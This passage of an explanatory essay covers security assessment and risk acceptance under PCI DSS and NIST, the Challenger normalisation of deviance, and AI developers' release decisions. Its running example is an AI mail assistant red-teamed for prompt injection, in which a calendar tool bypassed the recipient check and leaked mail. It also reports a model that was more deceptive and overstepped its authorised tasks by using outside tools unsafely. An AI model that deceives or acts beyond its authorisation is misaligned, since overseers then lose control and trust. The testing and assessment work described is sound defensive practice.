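Companies have less discretion over scans of internet-facing addresses. According to Young, in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, an approved outside firm runs these scans, and the company passes only when it has fixed every vulnerability that scores above 3.9 on CVSS, a public severity scale from 0 to 10. The fixed threshold stops a company from passing by giving a vulnerability a lower rating, but it is also less sensitive to what the vulnerable machine does.

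The council invited comments on the current version of the standard in June and July 2026 (Malone, 2026, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*), so some of these details may change.

### Federal systems: a finding, an owner and a date

US federal agencies follow a process written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which other organisations can also adopt. An assessor examines whether each security control works, and a senior official then decides whether the system may operate. NIST (2022) published the current assessment procedures as SP 800-53A Revision 5 and issued a patch release in November 2023.

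The assessor gives a verdict on each control instead of a single score for the system. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Audit*, a vendor's guide, lists the possible verdicts as satisfied, other than satisfied, and not applicable. The mail assistant resisted the attack in 194 of 200 cases, but its recipient check would still be "other than satisfied".

Such a finding goes into a plan of action and milestones, which records the weakness, the planned repair, the person responsible and a target date. Control CA-5, reproduced on the Open Security Architecture website, requires this plan. Federal agencies must include it when they ask for permission to operate a system. For everyone else, NIST only describes it as useful.

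Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, assessors re-examine a repaired control, so an agency can't close a finding just by announcing the repair. The system owner may respond to the findings in an addendum, but the addendum doesn't change the assessors' original findings.

For systems where a breach would do moderate or serious harm, the assessor must be independent. NIST (2021) explains that the assessor can be an employee if the system's owner doesn't manage them. NIST warns that a supervisor's influence might otherwise affect which deficiencies are revealed. The same problem arises when a reviewer and a developer answer to one manager.

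CA-5 requires regular updates to the plan but lets the organisation choose how often, and it sets no limit on how long a weakness may stay open. An organisation could therefore keep postponing the target date and still have an up-to-date plan.

### Guidance for AI agents

Both sets of rules were designed for conventional systems, and most guidance written for AI is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that an organisation decide explicitly whether a system should go ahead, and that it document the risks it has left untreated. Its 2024 companion document on generative AI suggests testing a system's resistance to prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, advises testers in its 2025 list for language-model applications to treat the model as an untrusted user.

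None of these documents sets a permitted failure rate or a number of attempts for an agent. CAISI's advice on agent hijacking is more specific and recommends repeated attempts and new attacks for each system, but it is not binding either.

A company could therefore satisfy the retesting requirement in PCI DSS by rerunning static attacks that it has already blocked. If it wants held-out cases and an adaptive attacker, it has to write them into its own criterion.

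### Accepting a known risk

A company can accept the risk of a weakness if it can't repair it before release, or if it decides that the repair would cost more than the harm it prevents. In NIST's process, as Rolling Thunder Security summarises it, the authorising official reads the assessment and the plan of action and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it isn't, the system can't operate. The official can't delegate this decision, but can attach conditions and an end date to the permission to operate.

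Accepting a risk does not change the failed test result. A customer who reads the record learns that the assistant failed and knows to keep confidential mail away from it, whereas reporting a pass on a weaker test would have hidden the failure.

A risk acceptance should also come with limits that reduce the harm. PCI DSS has detailed rules for similar measures, called compensating controls. These are another way of complying with a requirement, whereas NIST's official may accept a risk that nothing offsets. A company may use compensating controls only if a legitimate, documented constraint keeps it from meeting the requirement as written. The controls must give a similar level of defence and go beyond what the standard already demands.

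In the standard's own example, a company sends administrators' passwords over the network unencrypted. It can't compensate by making the passwords more complex, because an eavesdropper could read them just as easily and the standard already requires complex passwords. A company waiting for a vendor's security update, however, could isolate the vulnerable part of its network, restrict which devices can reach it and monitor all traffic to it.

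By the same reasoning, the mail assistant's input filter can't compensate for the uncovered calendar tool, because the filter was already running when the attacks succeeded. Blocking all invitations to outsiders until the repair is ready would compensate for it by removing the route the attacks used.

An assessor must re-examine every compensating control each year. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, adds that an assessor who helped design a control can't assess it.

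Risk acceptances need an end date because the facts behind them change. At the earlier rate of 200 hijacked assistants a month among 100,000 users, a pilot with 500 users would have about one a month. An official might reasonably accept that for the pilot without agreeing to 200 a month if the system grows to 100,000 users.

### How acceptance becomes routine

An acceptance is easy to renew when nothing has gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied where this can lead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It broke apart because two rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, which let hot gas escape.

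The designers had expected no damage to the rings. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. They ran tests, calculated that a ring would still seal with considerably more erosion, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They found more damage after later flights, and each time they found an explanation and widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

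Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers followed NASA's procedures for reviewing risks, and each level of damage they accepted became the baseline for judging the next. No one had to break a rule or hide a danger. Schedule pressure was routine, and information was so scattered that few people could see the whole pattern.

The process continued even with formal exceptions. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had placed a constraint on launches in 1985 because of the O-rings, then waived it for flight after flight, including Challenger's last. Days before the launch, a tracking system listed the problem as closed, although nobody had solved it.

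The shuttle's record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. No shuttle had been lost in 24 flights, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, that record is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight. Challenger's final launch was also in colder weather than any of those 24.

The main criticism of Vaughan is that she attributes to culture what was an exercise of power. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, made this criticism in a 1999 afterword to his book *Normal Accidents*. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The criticism has merit, because the danger had not become normal to everyone. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in writing six months before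 the launch that the joint could fail and kill people.

Vaughan discusses that evening at length and argues that the managers, too, were applying the accepted rules about evidence. Both explanations could be partly right, and they call for different precautions. To guard against gradual drift, a company can compare every renewal with the original criterion instead of the level it last accepted, and ask for new evidence beyond the absence of incidents. Those steps would do little to restrain a manager with a release date to meet. To guard against that pressure, the person who accepts the risk must be someone the manager can't overrule, and a tester who objects must be able to reach that person directly.

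### Two decisions by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to decide what to do when a model or its safeguards might not meet the company's own standards. Those standards cover much more than prompt injection.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A tool-call policy can restrain an agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker, as this one did, as well as one that an attacker has hijacked.

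OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although it could have argued for relaxing the standard because the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and meeting the standard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI will investigate what made the model worse by that standard and keep refining the model. The company gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

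By this account, OpenAI gave up the release rather than change its criterion. But the press reports don't include the threshold or the model's scores, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand. The decision also covers only one model and doesn't bind the company for future releases.

Anthropic changed a criterion in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

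Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer who stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In place of the commitment, the new policy relies more on publishing safety plans and regular risk reports.

Critics answer that the new version no longer requires a pause when competitors are close, which is when a promise to pause matters most. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that raises an alarm. His worry closely resembles the process Vaughan described.

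The new version is more likely to allow a developer with inadequate safeguards to continue, so the change weakens the rule in the sense used for the mail assistant's test. Anthropic could still be right that the weaker rule leads to a better outcome, since that depends on how its competitors would behave. Even then, Anthropic's continued development of models is weaker evidence that it considers its safeguards adequate than it was under the old rule. In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly, and there is no public sign that it did so to rescue a model that had just failed.

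### The mail assistant's record

Once the company has repaired and retested its mail assistant, the completed record might look like this, with invented names, dates and results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No attack may cause mail to reach an address the user did not authorise. The wording dates from before the first test. |
| Original result, 7 September | Fail: 6 of 200 cases, with up to 10 attempts per case and no failures permitted. |
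| Cause by layer | Tool-call policy: the calendar tool bypassed the recipient check (4 cases), and the rule allowed a whole domain (1 case). Test: the success check counted an unsent draft (1 case). The input filter and the model let the injection through in all 6. |
| Repair, 18 September | J. Carvalho's team moved the recipient check to the mail server, where it covers every tool that sends through the company's system. The rule now permits only exact addresses. |
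| Test correction | The success check now reads the delivery log. Carvalho proposed this. A. Mensah, a tester from outside the team, approved it after confirming that the new check caught all 5 real leaks on the unrepaired assistant. Mensah also rescored the 194 passes and ran the draft case's remaining attempts, and found no other leak. Corrected original result: 5 of 200, still a fail. |
| Retest, 28 September | The 5 real failures, 50 attempts each: no leak. All 200 cases: no leak. The attacker's calls issued by a script, with the filter off: no leak. Adaptive attacker on 40 held-out cases: 3 leaks, all through an outside document service that sends its own notifications. After Carvalho's team switched off sharing with outsiders: no leak in those 40 or in 40 new ones. The same attacker beat the unrepaired assistant in 17 of the first 40. |
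| Ordinary tasks | 91 of 100 completed before the changes and 86 after. The 5 lost tasks all involved sharing documents with outsiders. |
| Remaining risk | An injection can still leave a draft addressed to a stranger, which the user might send by mistake. P. Lindqvist, head of security, accepts this until 4 January or until the assistant has 5,000 users, whichever comes first. Until then, a warning names any new address before the user sends a draft. |
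| Release decision, 5 October | Lindqvist approves release with outside document sharing switched off. Result for this configuration: pass. Outside document sharing stays in the plan of action as a failure. Owner: Carvalho. Target date: 30 November. |

The 40 new cases are there because the first 40 had stopped being held out once Carvalho's team had learned from them.

The pass covers only the configuration the testers examined, and NIST describes an assessment as a snapshot in time. If the company later replaces the language model, the results of the scripted tests still apply, because those tests didn't involve the model. The tests of the model and the ordinary tasks would need repeating. A new tool that can contact outsiders is a more serious change, since it might send mail by a route the check doesn't cover, as the calendar tool did.

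Lindqvist may want to renew the acceptance in January. The number of users who sent a draft to a stranger after reading the warning would be useful evidence for that decision, but the company will have that number only if it starts counting on the day of release.
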